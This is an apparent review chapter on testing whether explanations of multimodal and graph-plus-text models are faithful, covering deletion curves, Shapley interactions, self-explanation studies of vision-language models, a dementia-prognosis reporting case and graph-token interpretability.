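When an explanation fails only one of the two tests, the failure needs interpreting. For example, if the photo shows two red buses, an explanation that marks only one of them fails the first test but passes the second.

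### A deletion curve

The result of removing all the highlighted parts at once depends on how many parts one decides to highlight. A deletion curve avoids that decision by removing parts gradually, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. Suppose the score for "red" is 0.90 with the full photo and question, and 0.20 when every image region and word is gone:

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
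| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Least important first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Joining the five points with straight lines gives the area under the first curve:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.90}{2} + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.25 + \frac{0.20}{2}\right) = 0.40.$$

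A lower area is better, but 0.40 is hard to interpret without the 0.60 for random removal as a baseline. Another common score is the gap between the first and last rows, here 0.35, which also rewards a method for identifying the parts that don't matter. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of score and removes 1% of the input at a time. Chefer's deletion tests also removed parts in order, but measured accuracy over many examples.

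### Randomised weights and harmless changes

Some heat maps mostly trace the outlines of prominent objects and would look much the same for any model. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attribution methods can produce plausible maps that are insensitive to the model or the data. Randomising the model's weights and generating the map again exposes insensitivity to the model. If the two maps have a rank correlation of 0.9, very little in the original came from what the model had learned.

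Passing this randomisation test proves little, because a method that drew a new random map each time would pass too. With a fusion model, researchers can also randomise only the part that processes the question. If the map over the photo stays the same, it probably never reflected the question.

Agarwal gives an example of an unstable explanation. A slight change to a photo of a white dog beside a bicycle left a model's caption unchanged but greatly changed the explanation, a ranked list of concepts, which now placed "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador". This counts against the explanation, although the model may have reached the same caption in a different way.

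Stability alone also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a map that always marks the centre of the photo is perfectly stable even when the model relies on other regions. In Saifullah and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods, attention rollout was the most stable but was not among the four most faithful.

### What goes wrong with several inputs

When a test deletes parts of only one input, the other input can keep the score high. In the earlier Shapley example, the score for "red" was 0.9 with both inputs and 0.6 with only the question. If the test deletes regions of the photo and leaves the question whole, the curve will usually stay between those values. Even a perfect ranking, which lowers the score to 0.6 at the first step, has an area of 0.64, and the worst possible ranking has an area of 0.86. If the model ignores the photo, every ranking gets the same area. Studies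 that report the area should therefore also report the score with the whole photo removed.

Removal also creates unnatural inputs, a problem these tests share with Shapley values. Saifullah and colleagues tested several replacements for each kind of input, such as a mask token or zeros for text and an average or random image for pictures. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and kept the replacement that lowered performance least. They reasoned that all the replacements remove information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from unnatural inputs. But a replacement may also lower performance less because it leaves information behind. Blurring the bus, for example, would lower performance less than covering it with grey, because its colour would still be visible.

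Kamalov mentions another proposal, to remove the highlighted features and retrain the model. The training data then includes the gaps, but the retrained model may rely on evidence that the original did not use.

Testing each input separately can also miss the interaction between them. Suppose an explanation highlights the bus in the photo and the word "bus" in the question. One model adds the evidence from the two, and another uses the evidence only in combination:

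| Highlighted parts removed from | Score of the model that adds | Score of the model that combines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither input | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The photo | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both inputs | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Removing each part separately gives identical results for the two models, so only removing both parts together distinguishes them. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 for the model that adds the parts and 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4 for the one that combines them.

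### Agarwal's criteria

Agarwal proposes three criteria for explanations of multimodal models: modality influence, synergistic faithfulness and unified stability. In each, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the whole input, and $E_m(x)$ is the explanation for modality $m$, such as a heat map for a photo.

Modality influence compares how much the output and the explanation change when a neutral reference, such as a blank image, replaces modality $m$. If $x_{-m}$ is the input after this replacement, the criterion is

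$$\|E_m(x) - E_m(x_{-m})\| \;\geq\; \alpha_m\,|f(x) - f(x_{-m})| - \beta_m,$$

for some constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \geq 0$ and for all inputs. If blanking the photo lowers the score by 0.6, and the constants are 0.5 and 0.1, the heat map must change by at least 0.2. An explanation that hides the model's dependence on the photo will fail.

Agarwal also wants this criterion to expose an explanation that credits an input the model ignored, such as the heat map over the lungs in the pneumonia example. The inequality can't do this, because if blanking the X-ray leaves the output unchanged, the right-hand side is $-\beta_m$, and any heat map satisfies the inequality. Catching the fault would also require an upper limit on how much the explanation changes.

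Synergistic faithfulness applies the sufficiency and necessity tests to each modality:

$$|f(x) - f(x_m^{\text{keep}})| \leq \epsilon_m^{\text{keep}}, \qquad |f(x) - f(x_m^{\text{remove}})| \geq \epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}.$$

Here $x_m^{\text{keep}}$ keeps only the highlighted parts of modality $m$, $x_m^{\text{remove}}$ lacks only those parts, and the other modalities stay whole. Despite its name, this criterion does not detect synergy. If keeping the highlighted parts preserves the score of 0.9, the two models in the table above satisfy it equally well. It can also penalise a truthful explanation. If the model ignores the photo, the explanation should highlight nothing in it. There is then nothing to remove, so the score stays the same and the explanation fails the necessity test for the photo.

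Unified stability limits how quickly an explanation can change:

$$\|E_m(\dots, x_m, \dots) - E_m(\dots, x'_m, \dots)\| \leq L'_m\,\|x_m - x'_m\|,$$

$$\|E_n(\dots, x_m + \eta_m, \dots) - E_n(x)\| \leq L_{n,m}\,\|\eta_m\|.$$

The first inequality concerns a version $x'_m$ of the input that has the same meaning. The second limits how much a tiny change $\eta_m$ in one modality can alter the explanation for another. If $L_{n,m}$ is 2, noise of size 0.01 in the photo may change the explanation of the question by at most 0.02. This limit is harder to apply to text. Changing "bus" to "car" alters only one word but ought to move the heat map to a different vehicle, so the result depends on how different one considers the two questions to be.

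The criteria do not specify their constants, and lenient values can let every explanation pass. This happens with the modality-influence inequality when the output is a probability and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are both 1, because the right-hand side then never exceeds zero. They also leave the reference input unspecified, and in the earlier example, changing it from a black image to a grey one halved the photo's Shapley value. Until researchers agree on these choices, reporting the measured changes is more informative than stating that a method passed.

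### A comparison on documents

Saifullah and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons on models that process scanned documents. They applied 13 explanation methods and 17 measures to four models, eight datasets and three tasks: classifying documents, labelling the words on forms and receipts, and answering questions. Two of the models use only the text and its order, a third adds the layout, and LayoutLMv3 also uses the page image.

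Occlusion did best overall. It slides a window across the input, replaces the window's contents and records how the output changes. Raw attention also did well, as did integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one. Simpler gradient methods ranked near the bottom on most measures. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of features, did poorly on almost every measure. It had 200 samples to cover what could be hundreds or thousands of features. Many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

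Raw attention did much better here than in Chefer's tests on VQA, so a method's rank on one task is weak evidence of its rank on another. Occlusion's lead might have been smaller with different replacements, because the measures used the same replacements and the same grouping of features as the explanation methods, which made the tests very similar to occlusion's own procedure. This similarity doesn't make occlusion's explanations wrong.

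Several faithfulness measures ranked the methods similarly, but they use the same replacements for removed features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Two other measures were useless for comparing the methods. Monotonicity, which checks whether the score changes steadily as features are restored, was nearly always zero because slight noise breaks the pattern, and infidelity was almost the same for most methods. None of the 17 measures randomises the model's weights, and Saifullah and colleagues leave interactions between modalities to future work.

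The three leading methods also differed on which input mattered most. Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of features in each explanation and counted how many came from each modality. When LayoutLMv3 classified documents from one dataset, up to 80% of the top features under raw attention came from the page image, while integrated gradients gave more weight to the text. Occlusion gave the most weight to the image and moderate weight to text and layout. Attention can score only inputs that the model represents as separate tokens, and LayoutLMv3 has no separate tokens for layout. Removing the whole image and measuring how the model's output changes would be a sensible way to check these conflicting results.

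### Reasons in words

Written reasons are harder to test. A heat map specifies which regions to remove, but "because there are waves and foam" does not.

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected such reasons from people. For VQA-X, they chose questions that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer, because answers to easier questions, such as that a banana is yellow, are hard to justify. They added photo pairs from VQA v2, which make it possible to check whether a reason depends on the photo or only fits the question. VQA-X has 41,817 reasons for 32,886 questions. A second dataset, ACT-X, has three reasons for each of 18,030 photos of people doing something, such as mowing a lawn. For part of both datasets, people also outlined the regions of the photo that justified the answer.

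Park and colleagues then trained a model to write reasons and point to evidence. The model first answers the question, using one attention map over the photo. A second component takes the photo, question and answer and computes a new attention map, which serves as the model's pointer to the evidence. A language network then writes the reason word by word, using the features weighted by this map. The training data included the human reasons but not the human outlines.

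For VQA-X questions that the model answered correctly, people judged 45.1% of its reasons to be at least as good as the human ones. The map it produced to point to evidence played no part in choosing the answer, yet it matched human outlines more closely than the map the model had used to answer, with rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.22 respectively. Both comparisons with humans measure only plausibility.

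### Whether models describe their own inputs truthfully

Vision-language models can write reasons without special training. To test them, Parcalabescu and Frank compared what a model used to answer with what it used to explain. Their measure, CC-SHAP, starts with the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of each input token $j$ for each output token $t$, and averages over the $T$ output tokens:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}.$$

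The division gives every output token equal weight. CC-SHAP then compares the values of $C_j$ for the answer with those for the explanation. The score is 1 if the two sets of values are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

On a benchmark of correct and altered captions, three of four models from 2023 and 2024 had negative scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had a positive one. The models used the image more for explanations than for answers, by 1 to 30 percentage points. This may mean that the answers came mainly from the wording and the image was used to justify them. But describing a scene requires the image more than choosing between two captions does, so even a truthful explanation might show this difference. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that nobody can say exactly how large the contributions should be.

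They also tried tests that edit the input. One adds a hint such as "I think the answer is A" and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes to A and the explanation omits the hint. On open-ended questions, such tests gave scores of 0% or 100%, partly because it is hard to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. In one case, a model placed a horse "on the sidewalk" before the edit and at a "city intersection" after it.

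Javadov and colleagues made the claims easier to check. They gave ten models one of two inputs, for example a film's poster without its plot summary, and asked for an answer. They also asked what the answer would be with the missing input, and whether the present input was sufficient. They then supplied the missing input and compared. The figures are medians:

| Task | Answers the models predicted would change (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
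| --- | --- | --- |
| Film genres, from a poster and plot summary | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Network flow, from a picture and text | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Driving questions, from two sets of cameras | 1.8 | 28.7 |
| Whether a function is even or odd, from a picture and text | 0.0 | 7.4 |

More answers changed than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and none changed in the other two. When a model's output flagged the input as insufficient for naming a film's genres, supplying the full input changed the answer 77.6% of the time. But only 13.9% of the answers that changed had carried this warning. The warnings are therefore worth heeding, but an answer given without one may still change.

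Part of the gap comes from the method. The prompt included a sentence saying that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. For two models, removing that sentence raised the rate of predicted changes on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Asking for a self-report also altered some answers, but at least 60% of film answers still changed when the prompt format was held fixed. The models did better at locating evidence. On 55 driving questions, when their accounts named one set of cameras as decisive, that set was correct 97.3% of the time.

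### Explaining a prediction when a medical test is missing

Kamalov studied a system in which one model predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, and another writes the explanation. Kamalov used 307 patients with complete data, hid some or all of four inputs (an MRI scan, a PET scan, spinal-fluid results and a genetic test), and computed a Shapley value for each input. Kamalov then restored the hidden data to see how each hidden input would have changed the prediction.

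On average, the absent inputs received 12% to 23% of the total attribution, depending on how the system filled the gaps. When all four were absent, they received 28% to 45%. In one system, which filled each gap with the average patient's value, the absent inputs received exactly zero when the reference was also the average patient, but 18% when the reference was a sample of real patients.

Kamalov treats any attribution to an absent input as unfaithful. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, such an attribution may be faithful, because the model computed its prediction from the values substituted for that input. Even then, it would be misleading about the patient.

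Four language models turned the attributions into 51,200 short reports for doctors. With no special instructions, reports from the three open-weight models noted 48% of the absent tests, and naming those tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. But when these reports stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction, only 27% to 41% of the statements were correct. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 17% of such statements were correct with no special instructions and 82% with a fixed template.

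Checking each claim against the prediction model and returning the errors for revision raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This shows that the models can correct a claim when given the reason it is wrong. However, a clinic could not run this check for a patient whose scan was really missing, because the check needs the scan.

Automatic checks can also miss errors. Kamalov had Claude Fable 5.1 annotate 50 reports from the open-weight models, and a physician confirmed the annotations. In 27 reports, at least one claim gave the wrong direction for a factor's effect on risk or misstated a fact about the patient. The rule-based checker had flagged none of them.

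### Whether explanations help people

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Each of the 280 participants received one question with 100 different photos. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photos, some participants learned after each prediction what the model had done.

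This feedback raised people's accuracy on the remaining photos from 63% to 76% for predicting whether the model would be right, and from 21% to 51% for predicting its exact answer. People learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photo showed. Attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and bars showing the model's confidence made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The study covered one model and seven questions, and repeating a question 100 times makes feedback especially useful, so the study doesn't rule out that these explanations help in other settings.

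Park and colleagues found that explanations helped people judge whether their model had answered correctly. People who saw the photo, the question and the correct answer judged this correctly in 57.5% of cases without an explanation and 70.0% with a written reason and pointing. But the model writes its reason to fit its own answer, so the reason can reveal that answer. If the correct answer is "mowing lawn" and the reason mentions a vacuum cleaner, the model was evidently wrong. People can use this clue even if the reason has nothing to do with how the model chose its answer.

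*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a user study in which people reliably used a document model's explanations to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. However, stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, and in Alipour's study people were most likely to miss an error when they found the explanation helpful.

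Double-checking also requires access to the input. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers people who rely on a model because they cannot see the image, such as blind users. In its example, a model wrongly says that it is noon in a photo, citing a clock on a building and the shadows. A sighted user could check those details against the photo, but a blind user has only the explanation, which sounds convincing.

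## Why these methods fail on models that combine a graph with text

When a model's input is a social network, sighted users can check its predictions little better than blind users can, because nobody can verify a prediction of someone's political party by glancing at thousands of posts and likes. The four families of methods also have deeper problems with such models, which depend on how the model combines the graph with the text.

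### The two designs

The GNN design, which failed on Costello and Whitehouse, uses a text encoder to create each node's starting vector. It then predicts from the node's vector after message passing.

In the graph-token design, a language model makes the prediction. Petkar, K and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = M_l\big(M_P(M_g(\mathcal{G}, n_i)) \,\|\, W(f_i) \,\|\, W(q)\big).$$

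In a graph-language model, the graph encoder $M_g$ turns the graph $\mathcal{G}$ around node $n_i$ into a vector. The projector $M_P$ converts this vector into graph tokens, which are vectors of the same size as the word embeddings of the language model $M_l$. The model then concatenates ($\|$) these tokens with the embedded words of the node's own text, $W(f_i)$, and of the question, $W(q)$.

Graph tokens represent different things in different models. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two models. TEA-GLM uses a GNN to compress a node and its neighbourhood into one vector, then projects that vector into five tokens. LLaGA arranges the node and a sample of its neighbours in a tree of fixed shape and gives each position its own token, with padding where there are too few neighbours. It uses 111 tokens to classify a node. In both models, graph tokens encode text as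 well as links, because the encoder starts from text vectors.

### Why the links and the text cannot be separated

Suppose a user's text has the value 1, the user's two neighbours have text values 3 and 5, and the model outputs the mean of the three.

| | With links | Without links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With text | 3 | 1 |
| Without text | 0 | 0 |

The text adds 1 by itself and 3 when the links are present, so its Shapley value is 2. The links add 0 by themselves and 2 when the text is present, so their Shapley value is 1. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, and the links' entire value is their half of it. In this model, the links have no effect apart from the text they carry, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of the prediction came from the links alone.

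Even that conclusion depends on what replaces the missing text. If the model added its inputs instead of averaging them, and the replacement text had the value 1 for everyone, the output would be 3 with links and 1 without them. The links would then have an effect even without real text, because the sum would depend on the number of neighbours.

In the original example, the neighbour with text value 5 contributes 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 to the output. We can credit that amount to the link and the text together, but dividing it between them is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally by convention, and this split doesn't correspond to anything in the model's computation.

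### Attention over neighbours

Some GNNs replace the plain average with attention. In a graph attention network, the weight that node $v$ gives to neighbour $u$ is

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \exp(s_{vr})}, \qquad s_{vu} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[Wh_v \,\|\, Wh_u]\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of nodes linked to $v$, $h_v$ and $h_u$ are the two nodes' current vectors, $W$ and $a$ are learned, and LeakyReLU is a simple non-linear function. A node gets a weight only if it is linked to $v$, and the size of the weight depends on vectors made from text. If such a model gave a weight of 0.7 to the Democrat whose posts Ryan Costello had liked, the weight would not show whether the likes or the Democrat's words mattered.

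The weight can also be uninformative about both the graph and the text. If the sum covers only neighbours and a user has just one, that neighbour gets a weight of 1 whatever they wrote. From the second layer on, $h_u$ also contains text from $u$'s own neighbours, so a high weight may come from what someone further away in the graph wrote.

### Cutting a link or blanking the words

Counterfactual methods seem better suited, because one can edit the links and the text separately. In the example, cutting the link to the neighbour with text value 5 lowers the output by 1, to (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Keeping the link but blanking that neighbour's text lowers the output by 1.67, to (1 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1.33.

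Cutting the link also removes the text that arrived through it and raises the weight of each remaining value from 1/3 to 1/2. Blanking the text leaves an empty neighbour that still counts in the average. Linking an empty neighbour therefore lowers the output from 2 to 1.33, and filling in its text then raises the output to 3. In that order, the link's measured effect is negative, even though adding the neighbour and its text together raises the output from 2 to 3. If the model summed the values instead of averaging them, cutting the link and blanking the text would both give 4, so the averaging causes the difference between the two edits.

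Cutting a link has further side effects in real GNNs. In a graph convolutional network, each message's weight depends on how many links the two nodes have, so cutting one link changes the weights of messages along others. With two layers, cutting a link can also block text from accounts beyond the neighbour.

Which edit to test depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how they could change a prediction needs to see the effect of cutting the link, because they can withdraw a like but cannot rewrite another person's posts. To find out whether the model uses the neighbour's political language, an auditor needs to see the effect of changing the words.

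Many explanation methods made for GNNs, including the one in *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), explain a prediction with a small subgraph around the target node. According to *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026), GNNs with built-in explanations typically produce subgraphs too. If a subgraph keeps its nodes' text, it can preserve the prediction without showing whether the links or the words were responsible.

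### No picture, and no relations that read as reasons

A scene graph is extracted from a photo, so a reader can check it against that photo. In party prediction, the graph is already part of the input, so there is nothing to extract and nothing to check the result against. A scene-graph path such as "bus, man on its left, umbrella" also follows the steps of a question, but "Which party does this user belong to?" doesn't specify any links to follow.

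Knowledge-graph methods fail for a different reason. The triple (cat, capable of, climbing trees) helps explain the answer "cat" because the relation's meaning bears on the question. "Costello follows this account" does not explain why Costello would be a Democrat, since people also follow their opponents. The link is evidence only if linked users in the training data tend to belong to the same party, and in another network the same kind of link could be evidence of the opposite. An accurate explanation would therefore be statistical, for example that 12 of the 14 accounts a user liked belong to Democrats.

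Named relations do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful either, as the experiments with scrambled knowledge graphs showed. But they do provide content for an explanation, which a plain "follows" link does not.

### Reading graph tokens with a logit lens

Graph-language models might seem easier to explain, because researchers have many tools for looking inside language models. One is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to a token's hidden vector $h^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$:

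$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\, h^{(l)}\big).$$

The result is a probability for each word in the vocabulary, as if the model had to predict the next word at that layer. For ordinary text, these predictions change from layer to layer, which gives some idea of how the model arrives at its output.

Agarwal tried this on TEA-GLM with the language model Phi-3.5 and Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations. The task is to predict each paper's topic. For a paper whose correct label was "theory", the words and probabilities read from the graph tokens stayed the same across the layers, while those read from the text tokens changed. Agarwal concludes that methods made for text cannot be applied directly to graphs.

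The graph tokens can still contain useful information despite this result. The logit lens treats a hidden vector as a partly formed word prediction, but graph-language models typically aren't trained to predict words from graph tokens. Later text tokens can still take information from a graph token through attention. Petkar and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the graph tokens of TEA-GLM and a similar model, GraphToken. On Cora and CiteSeer, another citation dataset, the classifier was nearly as accurate as the full models. The tokens therefore contained the information needed to predict the label, in a form that the lens could not turn into words.

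Zhang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on three citation datasets, using TEA-GLM built on a different family of language model. Most graph tokens gave word fragments, punctuation or generic terms with low probability. From about layer 20, the first two tokens often gave "paper". The readings therefore changed somewhat across layers, but "paper" doesn't help explain why a model chose one topic over another.

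Those two tokens were sinks, which the study defines by extreme values in a few dimensions of the hidden vector. They did not always draw the most attention. To find out whether such tokens matter, the researchers removed the two strongest sinks, or two random other graph tokens, and measured accuracy at classifying nodes. For LLaGA the results were:

| Dataset | All tokens (%) | Two strongest sinks removed (%) | Two random other tokens removed (%) |
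| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arxiv | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Cora | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| PubMed | 94.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |

LLaGA's two strongest sinks were always padding, so an explanation based on the largest activations would point to positions that contain no node. Padding also received more attention when a node had fewer neighbours. In link prediction, removing random tokens did only slightly more harm than removing sinks.

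### Whether graph-language models use the graph

An explanation that cites a user's links is wrong if the model ignores them. Petkar and colleagues tested this by replacing the graph tokens with a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that is the same for every input. The soft-prompted model receives the node's text but no graph. They also trained ordinary GNNs. The table gives accuracy for the best GNN on each dataset, and for GraphToken and the soft prompt with the same language model, Llama3-8B:

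| Dataset | Best GNN (%) | GraphToken (%) | Soft prompt, no graph (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | 93.9 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Photo | 96.5 | 76.6 | 74.9 |
| History | 83.2 | 85.9 | 85.0 |
| Arxiv | 73.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Cora | 87.3 | 86.7 | 28.7 |
| CiteSeer | 72.3 | 53.2 | 18.2 |

On the first four datasets, the graph tokens added less than two points or nothing. Petkar and colleagues call these datasets "semantically sufficient", meaning that text is enough. They call Cora and CiteSeer "structurally sufficient", because the GNNs did well on them and the soft-prompted model did badly.

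The second label is doubtful. The GNNs were not graph-only models, because they also received a vector of features for each node. Other work suggests that text alone is enough to classify most papers in these two datasets. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, gave a language model each paper's description but no information about its neighbours, and it scored 85.4% on Cora and 77.7% on CiteSeer. The versions of the data may differ, but a gap of more than 50 points suggests a problem with the soft-prompted model's training or input.

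Petkar and colleagues then built CLEGR, a benchmark of 1,000 artificial subway networks and about 54,000 questions, meant to require both the graph and the text. Some questions only require looking up a fact, such as what music a station plays. Others require reasoning over the network, such as finding the shortest route that uses only air-conditioned lines. The graph-language models answered nearly all the factual questions correctly but did no better than soft-prompted models on the reasoning questions. The graph-language models also had no clear advantage on networks about three times as large, or when transferred to questions about computer networks.

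This evidence that the models don't use graphs is weaker than it first appears. Every model in these tests also received the network as text, so the soft-prompted models had the links too. The graph encoder pooled all the stations into a single representation, which is a poor way to store a route. The experiment shows that these graph tokens add little to a written description of the same graph.

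Changing the links is a more direct test. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewired the graph to cause errors, making as many changes per node as the node had links. On PubMed, an ordinary GNN's score fell from 80.9% to 23.6% and LLaGA's from 92.1% to 60.3%. GraphGPT's fell only from 80.7% to 80.5%, and TEA-GLM's from 79.5% to 79.2%. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also receive the central node's text as words, while LLaGA receives only graph tokens. An explanation that credits the links for GraphGPT's or TEA-GLM's predictions on this dataset would almost certainly be false.

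LLaGA's fall does not prove that it uses the graph's structure. It builds its tokens from the text of individual nodes, so rewiring the graph also changes which texts it receives. Xu and colleagues replaced LLaGA's tree with an unordered list of neighbours and retrained the model. Average accuracy over six datasets rose from 69.5% to 74.5%, and it was 75.3% with no neighbours. Most of the gain came from datasets in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Replacing the GNN in GraphToken with a plain network that ignores links raised the average from 67.5% to 76.3%, but made little difference on Cora and CiteSeer. Because these models were retrained, the results show what the tasks require rather than what any existing model does.

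Attention is also a misleading guide to whether a model uses the links in a graph. On Cora, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that GraphGPT gave a substantial share of its attention to graph tokens in early, middle and late layers. Yet rewiring the links hardly lowered its accuracy on PubMed, and on a version of Cora its accuracy rose from 18.7% to 21.0%. The model may have used the text information in the graph tokens instead of the links, or the tokens may not have affected its answers at all.

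They also tried changing the instruction, a useful test in VQA. When they asked LLaGA for the *least* likely category, it repeated its original correct answer about 97% of the time. It usually named a category even when they replaced the task with a sentence about ducks planning a concert. If asked to explain its answer, such a model would probably name a category instead of giving an explanation.

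### Methods that partly work

Some of these failures come from how researchers train the models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning*, argue that training only on text answers gives a model little reason to use the graph. They add a second objective, so that the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}.$$

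In one version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}$ measures how well the nodes' features and links can be recovered from the language model's output at the graph tokens. Accuracy at predicting links on Cora rose from LLaGA's 82.2% to 89.0%, while accuracy at classifying papers rose only from 88.8% to 89.9%. Attention to the graph tokens also increased, but the rewiring test would be better evidence that the model now relies on the links.

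Training can also enable a model to put the contents of graph tokens into words. In *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning*, Peng (2026) trained a model to reproduce a paper's title and abstract from its graph tokens and to predict whether two papers are linked. The abstract of one paper on activity recognition reads like signal processing, but its tokens decoded to computer-vision content and moved the prediction to the correct field.

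This is the clearest success so far in interpreting graph tokens, but the decoded text is a limited explanation. A model trained to write abstracts will tend to produce a sensible topic whether that topic came from the paper or from its neighbours. Removing the neighbourhood tokens lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Arxiv and by about 1 point on average over seven datasets, so the neighbours usually mattered little for classification.

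Peng also compared graph tokens with written descriptions of the same neighbourhoods. On four datasets that it had not trained on, the model averaged 57.4% with graph tokens and 28.1% with written descriptions. The same language model with no graph training averaged about 55%, so most of the gap arose because training on written descriptions made the model worse. Peng instead attributes the gap to the structural information in the tokens.

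Circuit tracing, which follows a prediction back through a model's internal features, has worked when the graph is written as text. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a five-layer version of GPT-2 on lists of links between numbered nodes. When the model had to find a path from node 4 to node 7, the trace showed it combining the links 4–5 and 5–7 before predicting node 5. Each link has its own place in the text, so a prediction can be traced back to it. TEA-GLM's five tokens, by contrast, are all projections of one vector that already mixes the neighbours. The GPT-2 model was also tiny, and the nodes in its graphs had no posts or abstracts attached.

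### Which failures are matters of principle

Explanation methods cannot, even in principle, fully separate links from text once message passing has mixed them. When a contribution is the product of a link weight and a text value, no better tool or larger dataset will reveal how much belongs to each. A method can report the interaction, or credit the link and text together, but any further division is a choice. Scene-graph methods also fail in principle, at least in tasks like party prediction, because there is no picture. Questions about a subway network are different because the graph has named parts and the question specifies what to look for, so a path through the network could explain the answer much as it does in VQA.

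Weak reasons such as "follows" come partly from the data. A network that recorded donations, endorsements and criticism separately would support better explanations, but only if the model used those distinctions. Peng's results suggest that the unreadable graph tokens are a problem of training and tools. When a model does not use its links, the explanation should include that fact.

Much of what made VQA convenient is also missing here because few people have built it. Common graph datasets supply a category for each node, but not the evidence a person would use to choose it. Tools for explaining these models in words are recent. *GraphNarrator* (2024) sets out the task of generating a paragraph that explains a prediction from a graph and its text. *GnnXemplar* (2025) found existing GNN explainers inadequate for large graphs with complex node attributes, and the 60 people it surveyed preferred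 written explanations to pictures of subgraphs. That preference is evidence that written explanations are plausible, but a fluent paragraph can hide how the model mixes links and text as easily as a picture can.

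## Explaining a graph-plus-text model in practice

The most reliable way to keep links and text from mixing is to process them separately and combine them only in the last step, but this requires retraining the model. Someone explaining a model that is already trained can still change its inputs, search for the links that mattered, or train a second model to describe its predictions in words.

### Separate encoders with a weight for each

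Ren and colleagues redesigned the party-prediction model because models that combined posts with links did not show how much each had contributed to the prediction for a particular user. They knew of no research on social networks that explained this combination. A misleading input could also spoil a prediction that the other input alone would have got right, as happened with Costello and Whitehouse.

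Their framework, Contribution-Aware Multimodal User Embedding (CAMUE), has three parts. A text encoder such as BERT turns a user's posts into a vector $t$. A graph encoder turns the user's links into a vector $g$. The main graph encoder is R-GCN, a GNN that handles follows, likes, retweets and other kinds of link separately. It receives the links but not the posts, so nobody's words travel along the links. The third part, the gate, receives both inputs and computes two scores for each user:

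$$H^{(1)} = \sigma\big([A^1 + \dots + A^m \,\|\, T]\,W^{(1)}\big), \quad H^{(2)} = \sigma\big(H^{(1)}W^{(2)}\big), \quad [e_\alpha, e_\beta] = H^{(2)}W^{(3)}.$$

The matrices $A^1$ to $A^m$ record the $m$ kinds of link, and $T$ contains the text vectors. A softmax turns the two scores into a weight $\alpha$ for the graph and a weight $\beta$ for the text. For example, scores of 0.2 and 1.0 give weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The model then predicts from

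$$z = (\alpha + \lambda)\,g + (\beta + \lambda)\,t,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ keeps it from depending on only one input. Training adjusts the encoders and the gate together to reduce prediction errors. It does not require the weights to match the inputs' contributions.

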